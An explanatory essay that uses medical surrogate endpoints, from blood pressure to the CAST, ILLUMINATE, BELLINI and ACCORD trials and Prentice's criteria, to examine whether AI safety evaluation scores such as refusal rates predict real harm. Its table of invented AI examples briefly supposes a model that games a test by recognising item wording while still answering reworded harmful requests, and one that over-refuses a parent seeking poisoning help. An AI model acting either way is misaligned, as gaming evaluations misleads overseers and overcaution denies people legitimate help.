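# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a model for validating AI safety milestones

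## Surrogate endpoints and AI safety milestones: the basic ideas

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because they can observe it sooner, more often or more cheaply. Blood pressure is the most familiar example. People take drugs for high blood pressure to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but few patients have a stroke in any given year, so a trial that counted strokes would need thousands of people and several years. Companies therefore test whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, and regulators accept a reduction as evidence that the drug will prevent strokes.

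AI developers rely on stand-ins too. Before a company releases a language model (a system that writes text in reply to requests), its staff send the model a set of harmful requests, such as how to build a weapon or defraud a pensioner, and record the share it refuses, called the refusal rate. This rate is a stand-in for harm prevented, because a refusal has value only if it stops somebody from doing harm with the model's help.

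The evidence for blood pressure as a stand-in is much stronger than the evidence for refusal rates. In *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021) pooled 48 trials with 344,716 participants and found that lowering systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) by 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13%. No comparable figure exists for refusal rates. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and objected that the field conflates measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. It is an open question whether AI safety could gather the kind of evidence that medicine has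 for blood pressure.

### Endpoints and trial results

The true endpoint is the outcome that matters in itself. In medicine, this is how a patient feels, functions or survives, a phrase used throughout the *Glossary* (2016) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) Biomarker Working Group. For example, thirty strokes among 1,000 patients over five years is a result on a true endpoint. In AI safety, the true endpoint is serious harm caused or avoided, so an equivalent result would be thirty frauds that criminals committed with a model's help.

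A biomarker is a characteristic, such as systolic blood pressure, measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment. It becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it as a substitute for the true endpoint. For example, researchers might report that a drug lowered average systolic pressure from 150 to 140 mm Hg instead of counting strokes.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 18 such trials. One of them, SHEP, assigned 4,736 people with an average age of 72 to the drug chlorthalidone or to a placebo and followed them for about four and a half years. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference in strokes must come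 from the drug or from luck.

Researchers usually describe such a difference with three numbers. The relative risk is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. If 100 of 1,000 untreated people have a stroke and 87 of 1,000 treated people do, the relative risk is 0.87, a reduction of 13%. A hazard ratio compares rates over time among people who have not yet had the event, so it reflects when events happen as well as whether they do. For people with no earlier cardiovascular disease, Adler and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.91 for major cardiovascular events after a 5 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure. This means that at any point in the follow-up, the group with the lower pressure would have these events at 91% of the other group's rate.

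A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the hazard ratio of 0.91, the 95% interval ran from 0.89 to 0.94. If researchers repeated the whole process many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. A hazard ratio of 1 means no effect, and the interval is entirely below 1, so chance is a poor explanation of the benefit. An interval from 0.75 to 1.10 around the same estimate would have left open the possibility that treatment did harm.

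### Candidate, reasonably likely, validated

US regulators sort surrogates by how much evidence connects them to the true endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines a candidate surrogate as one still under evaluation for its ability to predict clinical benefit. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale from disease mechanism or epidemiology, but lacks the clinical data to show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on such a surrogate, and has required a later trial to verify the benefit.

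A validated surrogate is supported by a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A company can win ordinary approval by showing an effect on a validated surrogate, without demonstrating the benefit directly. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) gives examples that include blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, heart attacks and deaths; the amount of HIV in the blood for the course of HIV disease; and haemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar) for the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels.

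A surrogate endpoint is validated only for a particular use. LDL cholesterol is a good surrogate for cardiovascular deaths when the treatment is a statin, but Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) warn in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* that it appears to predict less well for fibrates, another type of lipid-lowering drug. The intervention class is the set of treatments for which researchers have estimated the relationship between surrogate and outcome, and within which they assume it holds. A new drug that works by a different mechanism may fall outside that class even if it changes the same surrogate.

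The official label can also imply more than the public record supports. The FDA publishes a table of over 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. According to *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, the table doesn't state how strong the evidence is for each entry, but drug developers still treat a listing as acceptance.

### Why anyone settles for a surrogate

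Researchers use surrogate endpoints mainly to make trials smaller and shorter. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) reproduces estimates from 1989 that a stroke trial would need 25,000 people for five years if it counted strokes, but 200 people for one to two years if it measured diastolic blood pressure, the lower number in a reading. Counting strokes would therefore take at least 300 times as many person-years of follow-up.

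Some outcomes take too long to appear for a practical trial to measure them. Taylor and colleagues note that in chronic kidney disease, the outcomes that matter to patients may not occur for 10 to 20 years, so researchers can't wait for them in trials of people at an early stage of the disease. Now that doctors have effective drugs for high blood pressure, it would be unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo and count their strokes, and comparing a new drug with an old one could take too long and cost too much. When a serious illness has no treatment, a long trial can also harm patients by delaying access to a drug that works.

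### The same need in AI safety

All of these reasons apply to AI safety, and so does another. Kidney failure can take decades, but doctors can eventually count the cases. Nobody has yet observed the catastrophe that much AI safety work aims to prevent, such as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and if the work succeeds, nobody ever will. Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not help much in judging a single project. If the risk were 10% and a grant lowered it by one part in a million, no forecast would be precise enough to show the change.

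People therefore count milestones, intermediate results that a developer or funder takes as progress toward lower risk. For developers, the usual milestone is an evaluation score, the result of testing a system before or outside normal use. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. HELM Safety, a public test suite, runs models through five benchmarks and reports one average. Readers commonly take that average as a measure of the model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). Companies also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to certain tests and safeguards, and outsiders count these as milestones too.

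Even for everyday harms, a safety score is an incomplete measure of risk. Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure to each type of harm by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real requests that are harmful in that way. In their test of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the refusal rates for self-harm and hateful content were similar, at 97.8% and 95.1%. But hateful requests were nearly three times as common in the logs of real conversations that they used, and the estimated exposure was about 69 answered requests per million queries for hate and 11 for self-harm, a sixfold difference. These estimates still don't measure how often an answered request leads to injury.

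Funders of policy work face a longer chain. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an early account of its grants, Open Philanthropy admitted that it was difficult to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly help. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, describes what funders look at in practice in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*. One grantee reported 20 policy recommendations as a success and conceded, when pressed, that only a fifth had been implemented even in part. Lewars wants funders to insist on outcomes, such as a bill that passes into law. That is a sensible way to tell effective organisations from ineffective ones, which is his purpose, but a law is still a surrogate. Lewars grants that someone has to enforce it, that it may have unintended consequences, and that in AI it "isn't even obvious what makes a good regulation".

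Other donors look at an earlier step in the chain. The donor study *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* asks forecasters whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor will take a costly, documented action that relies on a project's work. The study explains that impact is difficult to measure and that uptake is a helpful proxy for it.

### Matching the parts

Trials of surgical, organisational and public health interventions use intermediate outcomes as surrogates, just as drug trials do, according to *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*. A new training method or a new law can therefore reasonably count as the "treatment". The other parts of the analogy are harder to match to AI safety.

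| Part | Medicine | Changes to an AI system | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person with high blood pressure | **No clear counterpart**: a model, a conversation or a user could each fill the place | A company or country, of which there are few |
| Treatment | A drug | New training, a new filter, a new instruction to the model | A law or a company's safety framework |
| Trial | Random assignment to drug or placebo | Random assignment of users to the old or the changed system | **No clear counterpart**: legislatures do not assign laws by lot |
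| Surrogate | Blood pressure | Evaluation score, such as the refusal rate | Enactment or adoption |
| True endpoint | Strokes, deaths | Harm in use, countable for common harms; **no observed cases** for catastrophe | Harm avoided across society; **no observed cases** for catastrophe |

The gap in the first row is less obvious than the others. A nurse can take a patient's blood pressure and later record whether the same patient had a stroke. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a Spotify paper about commercial AI products, Schultzberg (2026) explains why an AI team usually cannot do the same. The evaluation scores a model's outputs on test tasks, while the outcome is something that users do, so no single unit has both measurements. He instead treats each change to the product as a trial. Each change has an effect on the score and an effect on users, and a team can compare these effects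 across many changes. His outcomes are commercial, such as whether a customer's question was resolved, and a team can observe them within days.

### Ranking the evidence for a surrogate

Taylor and colleagues set out three levels that agencies commonly use to rank the evidence for a surrogate when deciding whether a health system should pay for a treatment. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* reports that an international guideline for drug regulators lists the same three kinds of evidence.

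The lowest level is a plausible mechanism. High blood pressure strains the arteries, and a stroke happens when an artery that supplies the brain bursts or blocks. A mechanism is easy to find for AI refusals, since a model that declines to explain how to make a poison does not give the user those instructions.

The next requirement is individual-level association, meaning that patients with better surrogate values also have better outcomes. Large population studies have found that cardiovascular risk rises steadily with blood pressure across the whole normal range. For refusal rate to meet this requirement in AI, systems with higher refusal rates would have to cause less harm in use.

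The highest level is trial-level association, which means that across many trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true endpoint. Adler and colleagues found that, among their trials, those that lowered blood pressure most also reduced cardiovascular events most. The AI equivalent would be a set of changes to AI systems in which those that raised the score most also prevented the most harm. Taylor and colleagues count evidence at this level only if it comes from the same disease, the same class of treatment and the same kind of comparison as the decision at hand.

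The second level does not imply the third. Among breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery, those whose tumour has disappeared by the time of the operation live longer on average than the rest. Yet *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that a new treatment's effect on the disappearance of tumours has not reliably predicted its effect on survival. One possible reason is that a treatment has several effects, and the surrogate reflects only some of them. For example, certain heart drugs suppressed the irregular beats that predict sudden death but still raised mortality.

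Regulators may accept a biomarker without the highest level of evidence when it measures the disease itself or a step directly on the disease's path. For example, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that in hepatitis C, the absence of detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment counts as a validated surrogate on the basis of many observational studies, because doctors regard it as a cure of the infection.

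The evidence for a surrogate endpoint is often weak. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examines cancer-drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Eighteen of the appraisals relied on surrogates, 37 in total. Randomised trials supported 11 of these surrogates, observational studies supported 7, and clinical opinion supported 12. The appraisals offered no evidence for the other 7.

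Schultzberg observes that teams typically validate AI evaluations by checking whether an automated judge agrees with human judges about single outputs, or whether a benchmark ranks models in the order that people would. Neither check compares a change's effect on the score with its effect on users.

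## Drugs that improved the surrogate and harmed patients

More than once, a plausible mechanism and an individual-level association have led doctors to use treatments that killed people. In each of the four cases below, patients with better surrogate values did better on average and a treatment improved those values, but a randomised trial then found more deaths among recipients. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

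### CAST: suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack develop premature ventricular beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Most patients never notice them. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that ventricular arrhythmia is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Many of these deaths are sudden, because the lower chambers start to quiver instead of pumping. A premature beat can trigger that quivering, so cardiologists reasoned that a drug that suppressed the beats would prevent the deaths.

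By the late 1980s the FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening or troublesome arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them widely for harmless premature beats. In the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. He adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would themselves cause arrhythmias.

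Nobody had tested whether suppressing arrhythmias saved lives. Beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, lowered mortality after a heart attack, but it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The institute sponsored a pilot study of about 500 patients to find drugs that suppressed arrhythmias, and the full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987.

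CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine and wore a portable heart monitor. Only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first phase and 1,727 had qualified for randomisation. This design favoured the drugs, because every patient in the comparison had already shown the improvement doctors wanted.

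The trial's safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs in April.

A final analysis in 1991 covered more patients. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. The investigators continued testing moricizine alone in a successor trial, but they ended that one early as well. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports too many cardiac deaths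 in the first two weeks of treatment and little chance of a long-term benefit.

An individual doctor could hardly have noticed that the drugs were killing patients. They caused about five extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months, among people whose deaths would not have seemed unusual. In CAST and its successor, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Part of the difference arose because fewer of them had a history of heart failure or an earlier heart attack. Without a placebo group, doctors comparing these patients could easily have credited the drugs for the lower risk.

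The investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know why the drugs killed people. The leading proposal since then involves ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues found in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (1995) that about 21% of patients had an ischaemic event within a year, whether they took the drugs or a placebo, but 55 of these events were fatal in the drug group and 17 in the placebo group. They concluded that the drugs may make fatal an episode that patients would otherwise survive.

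Two other findings fit this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reports that flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms in dogs during acute ischaemia at blood concentrations about 20 times lower than in dogs with healed heart attacks. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, but by 1.7 in the others. A non-Q-wave attack typically leaves more living muscle in the damaged area, and a later blockage can cut off its blood supply. But the excess deaths on the drugs were as likely to follow an episode of heart failure as an ischaemic event, so ischaemia may be only part of the explanation.

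### ILLUMINATE: raising "good" cholesterol

Torcetrapib was designed to raise HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol carried through the blood by particles called HDL. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, which is one of the most consistent associations in cardiology. Sviridov (2014), in *High-Density Lipoprotein*, writes that no large study has cast doubt on it. HDL also takes cholesterol from tissues, including artery walls, back to the liver, which could explain the association. Statins had already prevented heart attacks by lowering LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and companies hoped to do the same by raising HDL.

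Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including LDL. Blocking it should raise HDL and lower LDL. People with a defective CETP gene have unusually high HDL, which made the protein an attractive target. But *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) describes a 1996 study in which Japanese-American men with the defect had more coronary disease despite their higher HDL. Later genetic studies found that the defect had no clear effect on coronary disease.

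Pfizer tested torcetrapib in ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 people with type 2 diabetes or a history of cardiovascular disease. All took the statin atorvastatin, with the dose adjusted where necessary to bring their LDL below 100 mg/dl. The investigators then randomly assigned half to take torcetrapib as well and half to take a placebo, and planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

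Torcetrapib changed patients' cholesterol as Pfizer had expected, raising HDL by 72.1% and lowering LDL by 24.9% after 12 months. The company's chief executive told investors that the drug would be "one of the most important compounds of our generation". Days later, in December 2006, the independent experts monitoring the trial advised Pfizer to stop it after counting 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with a statin and 51 among those taking the statin alone.

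In the full analysis, the hazard ratio for death with torcetrapib was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events were also more common, at 6.2% with torcetrapib and 5.0% without it, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). The excess deaths included both cardiovascular deaths (49 with torcetrapib and 35 without it) and deaths from other causes (40 and 20).

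Torcetrapib may have harmed patients through effects unrelated to cholesterol. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg on torcetrapib and by 0.9 mm Hg on the statin alone. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. But within the torcetrapib group, deaths were more common among patients whose blood pressure rose less (1.5% of those with a rise of 2.5 mm Hg or less died, compared with 0.9% of the rest). Patients whose potassium fell most did die more often, which suggests that aldosterone played a role. The investigators chose these comparisons after seeing the results, and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups being compared, so neither comparison can establish the cause.

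### BELLINI: delaying cancer progression

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the bone marrow cells that make antibodies. Most patients relapse several times. Trials of new drugs usually measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. It takes less time to measure than overall survival, and later treatments affect it less.

Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that many cancer cells need to stay alive. It already worked against chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, and some myeloma cells also depend on BCL-2. The BELLINI investigators recruited 291 patients whose myeloma had come back or stopped responding after one to three earlier treatments. They gave every patient two standard drugs, bortezomib and dexamethasone, and randomly assigned 194 to take venetoclax as well and 97 to take a placebo.

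Venetoclax clearly improved the surrogate endpoint, with median progression-free survival of 22.4 months, compared with 11.5 months without it. Tests for small numbers of remaining cancer cells were also negative more often with venetoclax. But when the FDA warned doctors about the trial in March 2019, 41 of the 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of the 97 on placebo (11%). The hazard ratio for death was about 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to nearly 4. The agency stopped new patients from entering myeloma trials of the drug while it reviewed the data.

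Progression-free survival can improve even when a drug causes more deaths, because it counts only each patient's first event, whether tumour growth or death, and gives both the same weight. A drug that prevents thirty relapses and causes ten early deaths would therefore show a large improvement. But a relapse is much less serious than an early death, because patients who relapse can often take another drug and live for years.

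Infection is the most likely explanation for the early deaths. Venetoclax reduces the white blood cells that fight infection, and myeloma patients already have weakened immune systems. Eight patients in the venetoclax group died of infections during treatment or shortly afterwards, and none did in the placebo group.

The size of the harm is less certain than it first appeared. After nearly four years of follow-up, the hazard ratio for death had fallen to about 1.2, with a confidence interval extending well below 1. Patients whose cancer cells carried a genetic change that makes them depend heavily on BCL-2 appeared to benefit from the drug without an excess of deaths, although this group was small. BELLINI is therefore good evidence that doubling progression-free survival need not lengthen life, but weaker evidence that venetoclax shortens life in myeloma overall.

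### ACCORD: lowering blood sugar further

ACCORD involved haemoglobin A1c, the blood sugar measure that regulators accept as a surrogate for damage to small blood vessels. But most people with type 2 diabetes die of other causes, often a heart attack or stroke. In population studies, each additional percentage point of A1c was associated with about 18% more cardiovascular events, so many doctors expected that bringing blood sugar close to normal would also prevent heart attacks.

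The trial enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high cardiovascular risk. Their average age was 62 and their median A1c was 8.1%. The trial randomly assigned half of them to intensive treatment, in which doctors aimed for an A1c below 6.0% using any combination of drugs needed. For the other half, the target was between 7.0% and 7.9%. ACCORD therefore tested a treatment target rather than a single drug.

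Within a year, median A1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. In February 2008 the sponsors ended the intensive treatment early because more patients had died in that group. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients had died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group, so the investigators would have reported a benefit if they had counted only those.

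Later analyses of the trial could not trace the excess deaths to hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, though it was the most obvious explanation. About 10% of the intensive group had an episode that required medical help, three times the share in the standard group, and people who had such an episode were more likely to die whichever group they were in. But the extra deaths were concentrated among intensively treated patients whose A1c stayed above 7%. Perhaps the drug combinations did harm, or doctors escalated treatment most in the patients who could least tolerate it.

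ADVANCE, another trial with over 11,000 participants, lowered A1c to about 6.5% more gradually than ACCORD did and found no increase in deaths. The ACCORD result may therefore depend on how doctors lowered blood sugar and in which patients.

### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams to explain such failures, and the diagrams apply to any intervention. The last column gives an invented example for each, with a language model's refusal rate as the surrogate and harm to people as the true endpoint.

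| Diagram | What happens | Error if one trusts the surrogate | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The surrogate is not on the causal path from disease to outcome | One expects a benefit that never comes | Training teaches a model to recognise the wording of test items, and it still answers the same requests in other words |
| B | The disease causes the outcome by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | One expects too large a benefit | The model refuses direct requests, but most fraudsters split theirs into innocent-looking parts |
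| C | The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate barely responds to it | One misses a real effect | The company closes fraudsters' accounts, which prevents fraud and leaves the refusal rate unchanged |
| D | The treatment has effects of its own, independent of the disease | One misses a harm, or an extra benefit | A model trained to refuse questions about poisons also turns away a parent whose child has swallowed bleach |

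Diagram C shows how a surrogate can also lead doctors to reject a good drug. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, children's immune cells swallow microbes but can't kill them. Researchers expected a drug called interferon gamma to restore this ability and at first planned a short trial that would measure only that, but then extended the trial to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill microbes, so the short trial would have led the researchers to abandon it.

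If a drug changes only a harmless marker (diagram A), or blocks only one of several harmful paths (diagram B), patients end up no worse off than before. These diagrams can therefore explain why a drug helps less than expected, but not why it increases deaths. For that, the drug must have some further effect that the surrogate does not capture. Usually that means diagram D, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most plausible explanation for most failures. They also admit that assigning a case to a diagram is speculative, because even afterwards nobody fully understands the disease or the drug.

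The excess of arrhythmic deaths in CAST belongs under D, whether or not ischaemia was the trigger. It is still unclear whether premature beats are on the causal path at all. Maloney notes that beta blockers improve survival in these patients, apparently without relying on suppression of the beats. The beats may therefore be only a sign of a damaged heart, which would fit A. CAST cannot settle this because it measured only the net effect on deaths, and suppression might have prevented a few deaths while the drugs caused many more.

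BELLINI is the easiest case to classify, and it belongs in D. Progression is clearly on the path to death from myeloma, so the surrogate is not just a marker, and the fatal infections are an effect of the drug unrelated to how fast the tumour grows. The uncertainty is about the number of deaths and which patients are at risk.

Torcetrapib has caused the most argument. *Beyond Body Weight*, a recent review of drug development, attributes the deaths to the drug's effects on aldosterone, blood pressure and salts, which again is D. In support of this view, torcetrapib raises blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP for it to block. Sviridov objects that such side effects would have to be implausibly large. By his calculation, lower LDL should have cut mortality by 25% and higher HDL by another 75%, so the side effects must have added about 125% to produce the observed 25% increase. (That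 increase was in cardiovascular events; deaths rose by more.)

Most of his 125%, however, comes from the doubtful assumption that raising HDL prevents cardiovascular disease. Later evidence is against it. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, report that genetic variants which raise HDL alone show no association with cardiovascular disease. They estimate that lowering LDL reduces cardiovascular events by about 22% for each 39 mg/dl. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 22 mg/dl compared with the statin alone, which would mean about 13% fewer events. For events to increase by the observed 25% instead, the side effects would have had to raise the event rate by a little over 40%. That is a large but believable effect, and the true figure is probably lower because the full benefit of lower LDL takes years to develop.

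If blocking CETP were itself dangerous, other drugs that block it should also do harm. However, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that evacetrapib improved cholesterol values without changing the rate of cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.01). A fourth drug, anacetrapib, reduced events by about as much as its effect on LDL would predict. Nurmohamed and colleagues have an interest in the class, since their affiliations include a company developing another CETP drug, but the trial results don't depend on their interpretation. The best reading is that raising HDL brought no benefit because HDL was not on the causal path (A), and that torcetrapib also had harmful effects of its own (D).

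ACCORD fits the diagrams least well. If the drug combinations caused the extra deaths, it is another case of D. The mix of fewer heart attacks and more deaths would fit that explanation, with a benefit along one path and a greater harm along another. If very low blood sugar killed the patients, the surrogate itself caused the harm, because doctors had lowered it past the point where lowering it helps. None of the four diagrams shows a relationship that changes direction like this. Deaths were concentrated among patients whose A1c stayed high, which is evidence against low blood sugar as the cause but not proof, since a patient with a high average can still have dangerous lows.

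### What case reports can establish

Cases like these prove that a surrogate can fail even when the mechanism is convincing and the individual-level association is strong. They also show what to look for, chiefly treatment effects that the surrogate doesn't capture. But they don't show how often surrogates fail. Fleming and DeMets listed failures from cardiology, cancer, AIDS and osteoporosis in a table, but they chose those examples because the surrogate had misled somebody. Papers about expected successes, such as a drug that lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes, rarely become famous.

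Selection also leaves some failures out. The drugs in CAST were already popular, and their harm came to light only because a public institute paid for a trial that counted deaths. Without such a trial, a harmful treatment that improves the surrogate looks the same as a successful one and is never counted as a failure. The known cases could therefore make surrogates look either worse or better than they are.

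A surrogate's failure is also specific to the patients and treatments in which it occurred. The CAST investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether their result applied to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines later discouraged flecainide and related drugs in many other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. On that view, doctors overgeneralized from CAST after relying too broadly on the surrogate.

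To find out how often a surrogate misleads, researchers need trials that they did not select by result. Fleming and DeMets give one example, a review of 16 major AIDS trials. The surrogate was the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. Treatment delayed AIDS or death in 8 of the trials, and the CD4 count improved in 7 of those. It also improved in 6 of the 8 trials where treatment did not delay AIDS or death. The CD4 count therefore correctly indicated whether treatment worked in 9 of the 16 trials, little better than chance.

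## What would make a surrogate valid: the statistical theory

The AIDS epidemic drew attention to the need for a formal definition of a valid surrogate, as Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) describe in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*. Patients wanted quick answers about new drugs, and the CD4 count was the obvious quick measure, but nobody had agreed on what evidence would justify relying on it. Prentice proposed a formal definition in 1989, and statisticians have been correcting it ever since. Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, found 88 papers on the methodology from a period of about ten years.

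### Prentice's conditions

Prentice called a measure a surrogate if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. The treatment should change one if and only if it changes the other. He then derived four conditions that researchers could check in trial data. Below, Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate, T is the true endpoint, and f(T ∣ Z) is the distribution of T among patients who received treatment Z.

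| Condition | In symbols | For a blood pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | f(S ∣ Z) ≠ f(S) | Blood pressure differs between the drug and placebo groups |
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | f(T ∣ Z) ≠ f(T) | The number of strokes differs between the groups |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | f(T ∣ S) ≠ f(T) | Patients with lower pressure have fewer strokes |
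| Given the surrogate, the true endpoint is independent of the treatment | f(T ∣ S, Z) = f(T ∣ S) | Among patients with a pressure of 140, the stroke risk is the same on the drug as on placebo |

The independence condition in the last row is the hardest to meet. A drug with a fatal side effect violates it, because patients on the drug die more often than placebo patients with the same surrogate value.

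When a surrogate has only two values, such as controlled and uncontrolled blood pressure, independence implies that the treatment's effect on the true endpoint equals the difference in risk between the two values multiplied by the change in the share of patients at each value. Suppose stroke risk is 10 percentage points lower with controlled pressure, and a drug raises the share of patients with controlled pressure from 40% to 60%. The drug prevents 0.2 × 10 = 2 strokes per 100 patients. If controlled pressure goes with fewer strokes and the drug controls pressure in more people, the drug can't increase the overall number of strokes.

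The guarantee fails for surrogates with more than two values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data in which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients with low, medium and high surrogate values have the bad outcome, with or without the treatment, so independence holds. The treatment raises the share of patients with low values from 10% to 30% and the share with high values from 30% to 50%, while the share with medium values falls from 60% to 20%. The surrogate has clearly changed, yet 56% of patients in both groups have the bad outcome.

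A single trial can refute the independence condition but can rarely establish it. Buyse and Molenberghs used a trial of interferon alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful. Of the patients who took it, 54% lost at least three lines, compared with 38% of those on placebo. The surrogate predicted the outcome very well, and the data met the first three conditions.

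To check independence, the statisticians compared patients who had the same surrogate value. The odds of losing three lines (the probability of losing them divided by the probability of not losing them) were still 1.44 times as high on interferon as on placebo, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). The surrogate therefore passed the usual test, although an incomplete surrogate would often pass too in a trial this small. Among patients whose sight had held up at six months, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo went on to lose three lines, too few to show whether interferon did further damage after the surrogate was measured.

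The conditions also exclude useful evidence. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, point out that researchers can't use trials without a significant treatment effect, even when the results fit a good surrogate, as when a drug changes neither blood pressure nor strokes. They add that Prentice's definition concerns whether two tests agree, which only a large number of trials could reveal.

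### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 that researchers should estimate how much of the treatment effect the surrogate captures, since they could not prove that it captures everything. Let β be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, which means comparing patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

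PE = (β − β_S) / β

A perfect surrogate accounts for the whole treatment effect, so its proportion explained (PE) is 1. Freedman and his colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of its PE exceeded a value such as 0.5 or 0.75.

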